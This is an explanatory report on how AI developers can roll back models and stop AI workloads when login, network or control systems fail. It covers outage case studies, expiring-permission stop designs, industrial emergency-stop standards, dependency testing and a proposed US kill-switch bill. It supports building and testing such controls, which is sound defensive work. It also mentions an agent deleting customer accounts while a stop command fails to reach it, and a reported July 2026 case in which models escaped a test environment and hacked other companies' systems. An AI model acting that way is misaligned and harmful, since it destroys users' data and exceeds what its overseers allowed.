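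The first, on 19 July, was the outage in which automatic failover moved too little traffic. OpenAI says that cloud maintenance had made one copy of an identity database unavailable and that the remaining copies in the region could not handle the load.

Two days later, a provider's unintended maintenance and two database restarts stopped people from logging in to ChatGPT and other OpenAI products for about half an hour in total. People who were already signed in could carry on, and the models kept working, according to OpenAI. A customer whose programs had valid credentials could still have switched to another model, but a customer who had to log in to a website to make the switch would have had to wait.

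OpenAI's outage of 23 July lasted almost seven hours. A provider's maintenance system changed more network equipment than intended and removed routes that carried traffic into and out of one region. OpenAI's engineers moved traffic elsewhere, but the provider had to undo the change. The provider's automatic protection against floods of malicious traffic then began dropping OpenAI's genuine traffic in other regions, and OpenAI again needed the provider's help to stop it. A developer that depends on a provider needs a contact there who can act at any hour, and a way to reach that person when its own network is down.

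Renting from several companies reduces this risk if the companies don't depend on one another. SiliconANGLE's *Identity and access management failure in Google Cloud* (2025) reports that the failure of Google Cloud's Service Control in June 2025 also disrupted Anthropic, Character Technologies and Google's Gemini. Cloudflare's login product failed the same day because Cloudflare used Google Cloud too. A developer that rented accelerators from Google and used Cloudflare for staff logins could have lost both at once.

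Claude's servers use GPUs and two other kinds of accelerator across several clouds, according to Palcuie. This spread helps if the other clouds have spare capacity. On 26 and 27 March 2026, a network fault disrupted Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and engineers ended the disruption by moving the work to healthy infrastructure, according to a copy of Anthropic's report posted on Pingoru (2026). The rollback version should be tested in advance on every kind of accelerator it might have to use, since an old model that runs on only one kind can't move to a cloud that lacks it in an emergency.

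An outside supplier can also help. OpenAI reports outages on a page provided by incident.io, so the page is more likely to stay up when OpenAI's own systems fail. Google's status page went down with its cloud in June 2025.

### Repairing the model without the model

Some engineers use their company's own model to diagnose its outages, which creates a circular dependency. At Anthropic, Palcuie has consulted Claude before checking his monitoring dashboards since about January 2026, and the biography for his talk says he has "to fix Claude without Claude when it goes down".

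Palcuie's account of 31 December 2025 suggests what he loses in a complete outage. Errors were rising on Opus 4.5, but Claude was still working for most purposes and searched the logs. It found about 200 accounts that were all sending exactly 22 images per request, linked them to some 4,000 accounts created in the same way, and concluded that this was fraud. In a complete outage, Palcuie would have had to rely on his first impression. He would have treated the errors as an ordinary bug and would not have called the team that deals with abuse.

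Palcuie also has to catch Claude's mistakes. When the servers lose their KV cache, Claude repeatedly misdiagnoses the problem as a rise in demand and recommends more machines. Palcuie says that Claude cannot yet replace the engineers on call, and he worries that they will lose their skills if it handles all the easy incidents. Engineers with little practice at rollbacks would then have to run them by hand when Claude is down.

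The dependence extends to the deployment system. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes Claude as the first responder when the systems that build and test the company's software fail. Claude usually posts an analysis within 15 minutes, and a separate agent turns feature flags up or down during releases. People still review and merge Claude's fixes, so they should still be able to make repairs if Claude is unavailable. But Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, so without Claude, staff would have many more recent changes to search through.

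Neither account measures how much longer an outage lasts when Claude is unavailable. The risk is greatest when one fault disables all of a company's models, because staff then cannot switch to another of its models. Even when a fallback model is available, it may be worse at investigating the fault. When Anthropic tested its models on the code that had caused Claude Code's forgetfulness, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. Using another company's model would avoid most shared faults, but the developer would have to be willing to give it confidential code and logs.

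### Lost safeguards and released weights

A rollback removes the improvements in a release along with its faults. The GPT-4o update was also meant to improve memory and give the model fresher data, and OpenAI gave up those changes when it restored the earlier version.

Losing improvements in a rollback matters more when they are safeguards. According to Anthropic, pre-launch tests showed that Fable 5's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any model it had deployed before. Customers who moved to an older model therefore had weaker protection against misuse, although an older model may be less capable of doing serious harm. Staff have to compare these two risks before choosing a rollback version. If the safety filters are separate from the weights, staff can restore the old model and keep the new filters, provided someone has tested the combination.

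None of this works once a developer has published a model's weights. "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back," Paul Roetzer said of the GPT-4o case, as quoted by Marketing AI Institute. The developer can publish a corrected version and a warning, and websites that host the old file can remove it. But anyone who has downloaded the model can keep running it and can usually remove its safeguards.

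## Stopping AI workloads when the stop system may itself fail

Loading an older model helps when a chatbot gives bad answers, but a training run or software agent that is doing damage has to be stopped first. The stop system has to work even if the network or control plane fails at the same time.

### Stopping by command and by permission

In a command-based stop, the job keeps running until an instruction reaches it. In a permission-based stop, the job may run only while it holds a short-lived permission, which a central service keeps renewing. Staff stop the job by telling the service not to renew the permission.

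The hypothetical chatbot company might have an agent that tidies customers' accounts overnight. One night, the agent starts deleting the accounts. Staff send a stop command through the control plane, but it is overloaded, as OpenAI's was in December 2024, and the command doesn't arrive. The agent's own connections still work, so it keeps deleting accounts. If the agent had needed to keep renewing its permissions through the same control plane, the overload would have blocked the renewals too, and the agent would have halted when its last permission expired.

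A stop command reaches a job only if every component between the staff and the job is working. A job can instead run under a permission that expires unless it is renewed. Once renewals stop, ending the job requires only a clock and a program on the job's machine that enforces the expiry. That program should be separate from the job, because a hung job may never check its permission. It should also count the seconds since the permission arrived, in case the machine's clock shows the wrong time.

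| Fault | Stop by command | Stop by expiring permission |
|---|---|---|
| Stop service cannot reach the machines | Job keeps running | Job halts when its permission expires |
| Stop service crashes | Job keeps running | Job halts when its permission expires |
| Staff cannot log in to the stop service | Job keeps running | Job keeps running, because the service goes on renewing |
| Enforcing program on the machine is faulty | Job may keep running | Job may keep running |

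Expiring permissions do not help if the service is healthy but staff are locked out of it. Staff then need a cruder method, such as having a technician unplug the permission service, which halts every job that depends on it. Similarly, if the company runs several copies of the service, a copy that has lost contact with the others may miss a stop order and keep renewing the job's permission. Each copy should therefore stop issuing permissions when it cannot get an up-to-date list of stopped jobs.

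A company can combine the two designs. A command stops the job within a second or two if the network is working. Otherwise, the job stops when its permission expires.

### The longest stopping time

For a permission-based stop, the longest stopping time is

decision time + remaining permission time + work already in progress

Decision time runs from the start of the problem until staff order the stop. The remaining permission time can be as long as the full permission period, because the service may have renewed the permission just before the order. Work in progress is work the machine has started and cannot interrupt.

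Suppose staff at the chatbot company take 5 minutes to notice the deletions and order a stop. The agent's permissions last 60 seconds, and one step of its work takes up to 20 seconds. The agent then stops after at most 300 + 60 + 20 = 380 seconds, or 6 minutes 20 seconds. Shortening the permissions to 10 seconds would save 50 seconds, while halving the staff's response time would save 150 seconds. If the permission service itself fails, the agent stops within 60 + 20 = 80 seconds without an order from staff.

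The formula covers only the job itself. If the agent has already asked a bank to make a payment, the bank may complete it after the agent halts.

Staff decide faster when a stop causes little disruption. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), the international standard for emergency stops, requires a design in which nobody has to weigh the consequences before pressing the button. A developer can get closer to this by saving a training run's progress often, so that stopping it loses minutes of work rather than days.

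### Emergency stops in factories

Industrial engineers have long designed stops that work when something fails. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises the three categories defined in the machinery standard IEC 60204-1. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. Category 2 also makes a controlled stop but leaves the power on. iTeh's *Safety of machinery*, a summary of ISO 13850, lists only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops, both of which end with the power off. An AI job that saves its progress before halting resembles category 1 if it halts on time even when the save fails.

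HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends parts that move to the safe position when they lose their signal or power. For example, a spring can close a valve that electricity or compressed air normally holds open. A cut cable then closes the valve, just as a stop order would. An expiring permission stops an AI workload in the same way, since the workload runs only while the permission is renewed.

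Cutting the power is not always safe. HSE distinguishes passive measures, such as removing power, from active ones, such as emergency cooling, which depend heavily on supplies that may fail. ISO notes that a magnetic chuck, which holds a workpiece in place, may have to keep working during an emergency stop. An AI system that controls a building's cooling, or that people use to call an ambulance, would likewise need something to take over before it stops.

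Industrial standards also separate safety systems from ordinary control. IEC 61511 covers chemical plants and similar sites, where ordinary control keeps temperatures and pressures within their normal range and a safety system shuts the process down if ordinary control fails. The first edition, IEC (2003), requires the two to be independent enough that ordinary control cannot undermine the safety system, unless the company builds both to the safety standard. It also normally requires a manual stop, such as a push button, that bypasses the safety system's computer. The technician who unplugs the permission service does roughly the same thing. BSI's *Functional safety* (2017) is the British publication of the second edition, from 2016.

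Separating the safety system from the ordinary controls reduces common-cause failures, according to *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), a guide from The 61508 Association, an industry group. Engineers change the ordinary controls far more often than the safety system, and separation lets them do so without disturbing it. The guide describes designs ranging from completely separate equipment to control and safety programs running on the same processor. Designs with a shared network are increasingly common, and a shared processor makes independence harder to demonstrate.

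For the chatbot company, separation means running the permission service on a different cluster from the jobs it must stop. If they share a cluster, an overload will mostly cause needless halts, which are expensive but safe. Sharing a deployment system is more dangerous, because one bad release could break the program that enforces permissions on every machine and leave jobs running without permission.

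### What forced halts cost

A permission service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for 8.76 hours a year. If every job halts whenever the service is down, a company with 100,000 accelerators that cost it $2 an hour each would waste about $1.75 million of computing time a year.

Restarting adds to the lost time. If the 8.76 hours consist of ten outages, and each adds another 45 minutes of repeated work and reloading, the total rises to about 16 hours. A public chatbot with 99.9% availability would drop to about 99.8%, roughly doubling its downtime, because it would now need two systems to work at once.

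Longer permissions prevent some of these halts. As with emergency login credentials, the longest outage a job is sure to survive is the permission's lifetime minus the time between renewals. With 60-second permissions renewed every 20 seconds, that is 40 seconds. With ten-minute permissions it is 9 minutes 40 seconds, but a stop may then take nearly ten minutes longer if the company relies on expiry alone. Ten-minute permissions would prevent every halt if the year's downtime came as 526 separate one-minute outages, but they would barely help with a single outage of almost nine hours.

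The company could also run two copies of the permission service and let jobs continue if either one works. If the copies are identical, one faulty release or expired certificate could disable both. It would therefore be far too optimistic to assume that they fail independently, which would put both down for only 0.001 × 0.001 of the year, or about 32 seconds. HSE describes duplicate controllers of the same design that check each other as "extremely vulnerable" to shared faults.

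### How a bypass brings the weakness back

People tend to switch off a safety system that keeps stopping their work needlessly. The IEC requires designers to set a maximum rate for these false stops, called "spurious trips", before they build the system.

Suppose the permission service fails for the third time in a month and halts a large training run, so an engineer adds a setting that lets jobs continue whenever the service does not respond. Outages no longer halt training, but a job now stops only if it receives a refusal, so a broken network once again leaves it running. Staff may not notice, because the stop still works in every test where the permission service is up.

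Lengthening the permissions can have much the same effect. If staff extend them from one minute to 24 hours to get through a bad week, a job that loses contact with the service could run for another day.

Industrial rules allow bypasses but restrict them. IEC requires designers to specify how staff will clear each bypass, and suggests an alarm that stays on while a bypass is active. HSE expects companies to authorise, record and review overrides. If a safety system without a backup develops a dangerous fault, IEC lets the plant keep running during the repair only if other measures reduce the risk by at least as much as the working system did. If the repair takes longer than planned, the plant must go to a safe state.

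A person watching the job is unlikely to meet that condition. HSE assumes that an operator typically fails to take the correct action one time in ten, and one time in a hundred at best. If the automatic halt fails one time in a thousand, relying on a typical operator instead makes a missed stop 100 times as likely.

The chatbot company could prepare emergency permissions that each cover one named job and expire after two hours. Two people would have to sign each one, and staff would deliver it without using the permission service. The signers would accept that a stop might take two hours if commands also failed, so they should refuse to sign for an agent that can delete customers' accounts. This would keep low-risk work going without removing the halt from other jobs.

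### What AI developers have announced

In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that tracks and stops model workloads across its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts output if the system itself goes down. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that when the system failed, the halt covered all research jobs on frontier models, and that public services had separate arrangements.

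The 35 seconds start at the decision, so they exclude the time staff or automatic systems need to notice a problem. Halting on failure also exposes OpenAI to disruption from forced halts, although the company can probably tolerate an interrupted experiment more easily than an interruption to ChatGPT.

Anthropic has said less about its own system. Its co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC in September 2026 that the company has systems in place to pull the plug (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Jack Clark*). The article doesn't describe their design or how long a stop takes. Clark also asked whether outsiders should be able to verify such a switch, which would be difficult without both details. It is unclear whether Google DeepMind has published a comparable description.

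### After the halt

Like a kill switch, a halt to AI workloads stops the harm but does not restore service or repair a broken login system or network. It can also make the repair harder. If engineers search logs with an AI agent that needs permission to run, the agent halts when the permission service fails. Engineers should therefore be able to restore the permission service with ordinary tools that do not need its approval.

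Restarting also needs rules. Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop stays in force until somebody resets it by hand, and the reset must not start the machine. The chatbot company likewise needs to separate clearing a stop from starting a job. If engineers restore the permission service from an hour-old backup, it will lack any stop orders from the past hour, and the deleting agent could get a new permission and resume. The restored service should grant no permissions until staff have checked the list of stopped jobs. Staff can then approve jobs in batches, since thousands of jobs reloading their models at once could cause a restart surge.

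Deciding to restart can take much longer than stopping. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked other companies' systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations then continued, while the largest planned reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold.

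## Building and testing a separate recovery path

Emergency logins, backup modems and separate stop systems are all second paths, which staff use when the normal one fails. How much a second path helps depends largely on how often the two fail together. Let p be the chance that the normal path fails when staff need it, q the chance that the backup fails on its own, and β the share of normal-path failures that also disable the backup. Both then fail with probability

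βp + (1 − β)pq

The first term covers faults that disable both paths. The second covers the other failures of the normal path, when the backup may be broken for an unrelated reason.

Suppose the normal path fails in one emergency out of 100 and the backup in one out of 20, so p = 0.01 and q = 0.05.

| β | Chance that both paths fail | Roughly one emergency in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | 2,000 |
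| 0.1 | 0.00145 | 690 |
| 0.5 | 0.00525 | 190 |

A fully independent backup cuts the risk by 95%, but one that shares half of the normal path's failures cuts it by slightly less than half.

The formula also helps a company decide what to improve. If β is 0.1, making the backup five times as reliable lowers the chance of a double failure from 0.00145 to 0.00109. Halving β instead lowers it to 0.000975, even if the backup still fails one time in 20. A crude backup that shares very little with the normal path can therefore be more useful than a polished one that uses the same login system.

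### The beta-factor method

Reliability engineers have used the beta-factor method to model shared failures since Fleming (1974) published *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*. In this method, β is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its duplicates.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, includes a checklist for estimating β. As Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) explain in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, the checklist has about 40 yes-or-no questions about topics such as physical separation, differences in technology and staff training. Assessors total the points and look up β in a table. The result is between 0.5% and 5% for the electronics that make decisions, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for parts that act, such as valves.

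Those values may be too low. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations and proposed values of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment. An earlier industry handbook had used 5% to 7%.

Software is harder to assess. Hardware failures with a shared cause are often spread over time, but identical programs can fail at the same moment, as Wyman and Johnson point out in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) studied a reactor shutdown system with eight identical processors and estimated β for all eight at 0.045 for the hardware and 0.43 for the software. There were too few recorded software failures to count, so they used a scoring table that they had adapted for software. Their figures are therefore better evidence that software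 β can be large than of its exact size. Moving identical programs further apart helps only if they then receive different inputs.

A company can't easily measure its own β either. If its normal path has failed five times and the backup failed with it once, the obvious estimate is 20%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%. The next software release may also add a dependency that makes the old count irrelevant.

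The method also leaves out some of the failures that matter here. It suits groups of similar components, but a rollback has little in common with a technician pulling a plug. Hauge and colleagues also tried to exclude cascading failures, in which one component's failure brings down another. OpenAI's overloaded control plane brought down DNS this way, and a recovery plan has to include such cases. The formula is useful for estimating the benefit of a lower β, but lowering it requires finding and removing shared parts.

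### Listing what each repair needs

The list should start with a repair and the minimum it must achieve. *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (2026), which concerns factories hit by ransomware, uses the term "dependency blindness" for plans that treat systems as independent assets. A factory may restore its production software and still make nothing because the software needs logins, order data or a network. The paper's recovery target is a set of dependencies that is enough for limited production. For the hypothetical chatbot company, the equivalent of limited production might be one old model answering text messages, without memory or web search.

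Meta (2022) recommends asking what a service needs to reach minimal health, rather than the more common question of what happens if one dependency disappears, because Meta has thousands of possible dependencies and cannot test every combination. Its engineers used to search internal wikis, interview veterans and read old code changes just to learn which of two systems they had to start first.

Software can now produce much of this list. *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) describes a tool that watches network connections from inside the operating system's kernel. In three minutes, it found 32 connections among 20 services without reading their configuration. But the researchers built the test system themselves and sent steady traffic to every service. They say they have no evidence about code that rarely runs, a serious gap here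 because recovery code rarely runs.

*Retrofitting Service Dependency Discovery in Distributed Systems* (2025) presents a similar tool, Ripple, which maps dependencies between individual processes. Engineers can add it to a running system gradually without breaking existing connections.

### Finding the loops

Once engineers have a map with an arrow from each service to every service it needs, a program can search it for circular dependencies. If the arrows lead from the version store to the login system and back, neither may be able to start without the other. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes an algorithm that collects such services into groups that must restart together, then orders the groups so that a service restarts before the services that call it. *Model Discovery and Graph Simulation* (2025) proposes rebuilding the map automatically after every code change and simulating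 failures on it. Simulation takes far fewer resources than breaking real machines, although the prototype did not show databases as separate components.

Both methods build their maps from traces, which record the calls services make while running. Meta found that the dependencies it needed for recovery did not match those in its traces. Two services that never contact each other in normal operation may still need each other to start.

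GitHub therefore runs the deployment script in an isolated group of processes and sends its DNS queries through a program that blocks listed names, such as github.com. Other programs on the same machine can still reach those names and serve customers. If the script or a tool it uses tries to contact a blocked name, the responsible team learns which command made the request. This would expose the hidden update check in GitHub's hypothetical outage, as long as the script ran the tool containing that check.

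The system went live after a six-month rollout. Its main weakness is that it relies on someone thinking to add each domain to the list, although GitHub also records every domain that a deployment contacts. GitHub still expects some circular dependencies to get through.

An outage at Discord, a chat and voice-call company, on 25 March 2026 shows why adding spare machines is not enough. According to InfoQ's *Discord Reveals How a Hidden Circular Dependency Triggered Its March Voice Outage* (2026), a change to the voice system created an unnoticed circular dependency. The affected services had redundancy and automatic failover, but those protections were designed for components that fail independently. When one service degraded, it impaired the others that were supposed to restore it.

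### Removing or duplicating the shared parts

Removing every circular dependency would take a lot of work. *Untangling Dependencies @ Scale*, an account by Meta's engineers, describes the company's infrastructure as "riddled with circular dependencies" and says that outages caused by dependencies take twice as long to mitigate as others. Building a private replacement for every shared service would create new reliability problems.

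Under Meta's policy, if a dependency supports only a convenience, engineers should remove it or let the service run without it. If the dependency is essential and forms a loop, they must build a way around it, which Meta calls an escape hatch, and keep testing that it works.

Meta had one of these recovery paths ready when the service that distributes programs to its machines became overloaded. Engineers needed to start more copies of the service, but each new copy first had to download its program from the overloaded service. They had found this circular dependency beforehand and had a tested way to break it.

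Sometimes a small change is enough to keep a control plane running during a shutdown it directs. Before cutting power to whole regions as a test, Meta (2026) found that the shutdown signal also shut down the control plane that was sending it, so some services never received it. The engineers considered keeping a list of services to exclude, but chose to have the control plane ignore power-related shutdown signals.

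In the chatbot company's original table, the rollback and the kill switch both depended on the staff login and DNS. The company can create a second way to log in with hardware keys and a local account on each gateway. It can avoid DNS by keeping the gateways' numeric addresses on file, if its tools accept them. Meta has been adapting many of its tools to work this way, and gives a few essential systems fixed, well-known addresses.

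### Instructions, phones and people

To use a stored program, engineers need to know which version to start and where to start it. When a faulty scheduler at Meta stopped a program it depended on, engineers had to work out which machines had been running the scheduler and find the right version before they could restore it, according to Lopreiato and colleagues. The chatbot company should keep that information with its known-good versions, and keep copies of both outside the systems they repair. Printed instructions are fine for a short procedure, while a laptop with an encrypted disk can hold longer instructions and the necessary tools.

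Google's annual disaster tests, known as DiRT, showed how easily a written plan can fail. *Weathering the Unexpected*, a 2012 account of the tests, reports that in the first drill only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next drill, more than 100 people found the plan, but the conference line could hold only 40. During another call, someone put the line on hold and everyone heard the hold music.

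The organisers also tested whether staff could get approval to act in an emergency. When they simulated the loss of Google's headquarters, a system for approving business decisions switched to its backup, but all the essential approvers were at headquarters, and only they could change who was allowed to approve. In a simulated power cut, staff at a data centre needed a large amount of diesel and could not find the emergency spending procedure, so one employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

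A recovery plan should name people in at least two locations who may stop a model, restore one or spend money without further approval, and state what each may do alone. The company can test the phone numbers and conference line with everyone who would join the call.

### The main repairs an AI developer needs

The chatbot company could prepare its repairs roughly as follows.

| Repair | Parts it may share with the fault | Separate path | Keep offline |
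|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off a model or feature | Flag service, staff login, DNS | Edit a file on each gateway over a backup network | Gateway addresses and the exact edit |
| Restore a prompt or safety filter | Configuration system | Load the last good copy from the server's disk | A record of which versions worked together |
| Restore older weights | Control plane, version store, key service | Load weights from local disks with a simple start-up program | Decryption keys and a test for the restored model |
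| Stop a training run or agent | Control plane, network | Let its permission expire, or cut the power | Job list and machine locations |
| Remove a program overloading a cluster | The cluster's API servers | Block its requests, then use reserved administrator access | Network rules and administrator credentials |
| Restore staff access | Single sign-on, office network | Emergency accounts with hardware keys | Credentials, phone numbers and vault access |

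If money is short, the company should first build the paths for stopping models and jobs, because these need the fewest parts and prevent the most serious harm. Staff access should probably come next, since most of the other repairs need it. A separate path for older weights costs more because it needs spare accelerators and disk space on every server. The company can do without the chatbot for a few hours if it has already stopped the harm.

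The paths in the table can still depend on one another. For example, if the decryption keys and the emergency account credentials are in the same vault, a jammed door blocks both the model rollback and the login repair.

### BellJar

Meta's BellJar tests whether engineers can rebuild a service when nearly everything around it has failed. It creates temporary virtual machines that resemble production machines and discards all their network traffic, even between programs on the same machine, except traffic to systems that the service's owners list as still working, such as DNS or one storage cluster. The owners also supply the commands a person would type during the recovery. BellJar runs these commands, and the recovery succeeds if the restored service passes the owners' checks.

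This applies the overlap test to real software. If the recovery passes, it needs nothing outside the permitted list, so the same commands should work after any fault that leaves everything on the list working.

Owners start by permitting every system, then gradually shorten the list to the minimum the service needs to recover. They can then run the test on each new release, so a release that adds a dependency fails before it reaches production. After each pass, BellJar also regenerates the written recovery instructions from the commands it ran, which keeps the instructions current.

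The lists of permitted dependencies also reveal loops that no single team would notice. If the storage team's list includes the login system, the login team's list includes the certificate service, and the certificate team's list includes storage, none of the three can start first after a total outage. Meta compares the lists across its teams and asks them to remove such loops or build a way around them.

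BellJar shows how ordinary maintenance introduces dependencies. An upgrade from Python 2 to Python 3 made some recovery tools depend on obscure services. Permission checks made emergency tools depend on Meta's web front end. Even logging software, which seems unnecessary for a repair, could crash the tools that start containers (packaged programs).

Certificates caused a particularly difficult circular dependency because every container at Meta needs a certificate, including those that run the security services. Configuration can also be circular, because the system that distributes settings has settings of its own, as do the emergency kill switches. Caches had hidden some of these problems. Many owners first saw their service run without cached configuration or addresses during a BellJar test.

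Meta used what teams learned to build shared emergency tools that start containers without the normal scheduler and deliver programs without most of the normal packaging system. Engineers later used these tools to restore the scheduler in the incident that Lopreiato and colleagues describe. This is stronger evidence for the approach than passing tests, because the engineers had not planned the fault.

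But the incident also happened because Meta's checks had missed a loop in which the scheduler managed a data store that it needed itself. Meta wrote in June 2026 that it had "put the specter of circular dependencies to rest", which seems too confident, even if the incident came before its latest improvements.

BellJar is best at finding what a service needs to start. It can miss a dependency that appears only when the running service handles a particular kind of request, because whoever writes the test has to think of including that request. Meta now searches records of live calls for dangerous dependencies and asks teams to add the missing test cases. A few virtual machines are also unlikely to reproduce the surge when a whole region restarts, and an automatic test does not show whether a tired engineer can find the right command. After the scheduler incident, Meta's web infrastructure team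 required regular drills with the tools.

### Breaking things on purpose

Google tests its staff and live systems together in a programme called DiRT, which its reliability engineers founded in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. The organisers deliberately cause failures, which hundreds of staff spend several days dealing with, and stop some of the experts and leaders from helping.

Google simulated an earthquake near its headquarters by taking down a real data centre that ran internal systems. Some teams moved their services to their own office computers, but the organisers also disconnected the offices at headquarters because the simulated earthquake was so close, and the workaround failed. Losing the data centre also broke the login systems in ways that few had predicted and locked most teams out of their computers. Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over the alerts, but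 redirecting them required a system that was down.

A written audit might have found the alert system, but probably not the services on office computers, because teams improvised those during the test.

These tests are risky, and Google's DiRT tests have caused accidental outages and lost revenue. Google reduces the risk by having experts from several teams review each test, requiring a plan to reverse it, and staffing a command centre that can stop it. A team that knows its service would fail can exempt it from the test, but Google then counts the service as having failed.

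The plan to reverse a test needs testing too. Google once blocked access to one database out of a hundred to look for hidden dependencies, and many services unexpectedly failed. Engineers could not roll back the change because nobody had tried the rollback procedure in a test environment. They restored access within an hour using another method they had already tested. Google now requires a thorough test of the rollback before any such large experiment.

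Meta approached its power cuts in steps, starting with regions that were not yet serving users and with copies of production regions. It then cut power to its newest and smallest production regions, and later to large ones. It decided beforehand which damage was unacceptable, such as lost data or lasting effects outside the region, and accepted brief errors and some failed server racks.

Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure to see how a system responds. Netflix does this regularly in production, but there are too many possible combinations of failures to test them all, according to *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* by Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues. Even a system with 30 components has 435 possible pairs of failures and 4,060 groups of three.

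The chatbot company can use its list of repairs to choose which faults to test, starting with those that disable the normal way of making each repair. For instance, it could block the staff login for a few on-call engineers and ask them to switch off the chatbot for 1% of users. Next it could test pairs of faults that a single cause could produce, such as losing both the login and DNS in a network failure.

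A dry run tests a repair without applying its results. In *Pilot Execution*, Li, Cai and Lou (2026) studied 75 failed recoveries in eight widely used systems, 39% of which involved manual recovery. They judged that small changes, such as tolerating a minor error or reordering steps, could have avoided 63% of the failures. In one case, a damaged file crashed a database server. The system moved the server's work to another server, which read the same file and crashed, and this repeated until every server was down.

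Li and colleagues built a tool that sends a marked copy of a recovery action through the live system and keeps its changes separate from real data. It exposed 17 of the 20 failures they tried it on. For recoveries longer than ten seconds, it added about 18% to the time, which seems reasonable for avoiding a second outage. It is less suited to problems that build up over many recoveries. Because it uses the live system, it also can't help engineers who have lost access to it.

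### Decay, cost and added risk

Separate recovery paths decay because people seldom use them. Addresses change, keys expire, and the engineer who wrote the instructions leaves. Automatic tests can catch technical problems soon after they appear, while staff keep their skills by using the path. Google regularly uses its backup communication systems for this reason. The chatbot company could use its emergency switch for some routine maintenance, as long as it keeps the normal switch working too.

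A backup that is very different from the main system can also make mistakes more likely. Hauge and colleagues warn that technicians become less familiar with each device as a site adds more kinds of equipment. A simple backup with three commands may therefore be safer than a complete second deployment system.

A backup path can be expensive, but a company can roughly compare its cost with the losses it would prevent. Suppose the company needs 20 emergency repairs a year and loses $10 million whenever it has no working path. With p = 0.01 and no backup, it can expect to lose $2 million a year. A backup with q = 0.05 and β = 0.1 reduces this to $290,000, so it is worth up to $1.71 million a year. If β is 0.5, the same backup is worth only $950,000. These invented figures leave out harm to users, which may be the main reason to build a path for withdrawing a dangerous model. A small company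 with few emergencies would save less, so it should probably start with printed instructions, spare phones and a local off switch.

Every extra recovery path gives attackers another way in, and the intruder at Cloudflare in 2023 looked for this kind of access. Even an emergency tool restricted to one action has to check who is using it, and that check can bring back the dependency on a central service, as it did with Meta's web front end. Engineers should therefore test the tool with its security checks on and the central service off, because turning the checks off would hide any such dependency.

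No audit can prove that two paths share nothing. Both may depend on the same brand of router, cloud supplier or person's knowledge. A company can reduce this doubt by adding a backup that works on a different principle, such as cutting the power, and by adding each newly discovered shared part to its list. Some uncertainty about β will remain, so a company should not rely on the figure for β = 0.

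### Measuring readiness

The date of the last full test is the simplest useful measure of whether a backup path works. A test should count as full only if staff completed the repair with the normal path turned off. Any important change to the backup path should invalidate that date, because a test in March is weak evidence that the path still works after its login software changed in May.

Passing a few tests is weak statistical evidence that a backup is reliable. If it has worked in 20 out of 20 independent drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 consecutive successes. Automated tests can reach that number quickly, but repeating them under the same conditions does not show whether the backup would work under a different fault.

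The company should measure the time to regain access from the first alert until an engineer completes a harmless command on the affected system. It should run these drills without warning, including at night, and report the slowest result as well as the typical one. Cloudflare published no such times for its April 2026 drill, so its result is hard to compare with anyone else's.

Coverage is the share of listed faults for which staff have shown that a recovery path works. Suppose the chatbot company lists 12 faults. Its backup worked in tests of eight, failed in one, and has not been tested on the other three, so its coverage is 8/12, or 67%. Leaving out the untested faults would raise this to 89%, so the company should copy Google's rule against claiming a pass without a test. It should also add a fault to the list after every relevant outage, whether its own or another firm's. Otherwise,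 it could raise its score by listing only easy faults.

Meta grades its teams on dependency safety at four levels. At the lowest level, a team knows its most obvious dependencies from experience. At the third, it gets an alert about each new dependency and deals with any dependency loop it adds. At the highest, it has dealt with the risk from every loop. The levels help a company decide what to fix next, but they don't measure how long recovery takes, so a company needs to measure that too.

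Weighting the listed faults by how often they occur gives a rough minimum for β. If login failures cause a fifth of the chatbot company's normal-path failures and also disable its backup, β is at least 0.2. With the earlier values of p and q, both paths would then fail in at least about one in 420 emergencies. The company could work out how much a separate emergency login would lower that rate before paying for one.

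## What laws, standards and safety cases require

Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to pay for a separate recovery path. Some laws and standards require AI developers to be able to stop a model, and lawmakers in the United States and Britain have proposed more. Hardly any of them require that developers still be able to stop the model when the login system, the network or the control plane has failed.

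### The US AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would require the largest AI companies to have a kill switch. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), no existing rule requires developers of powerful models to keep a working ability to intervene. The bill covers companies that offer a model to others, if the model took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year.

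Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to be able to:

1. stop a model from producing answers;
2. end users' access to it;
3. suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
4. shut the system down.

DHS would also have to consider requiring measures matched to how serious and immediate the risk is. These include slowing the model down, limiting its users or computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The bill therefore makes the kill switch compulsory but lets DHS decide whether to require rollback.

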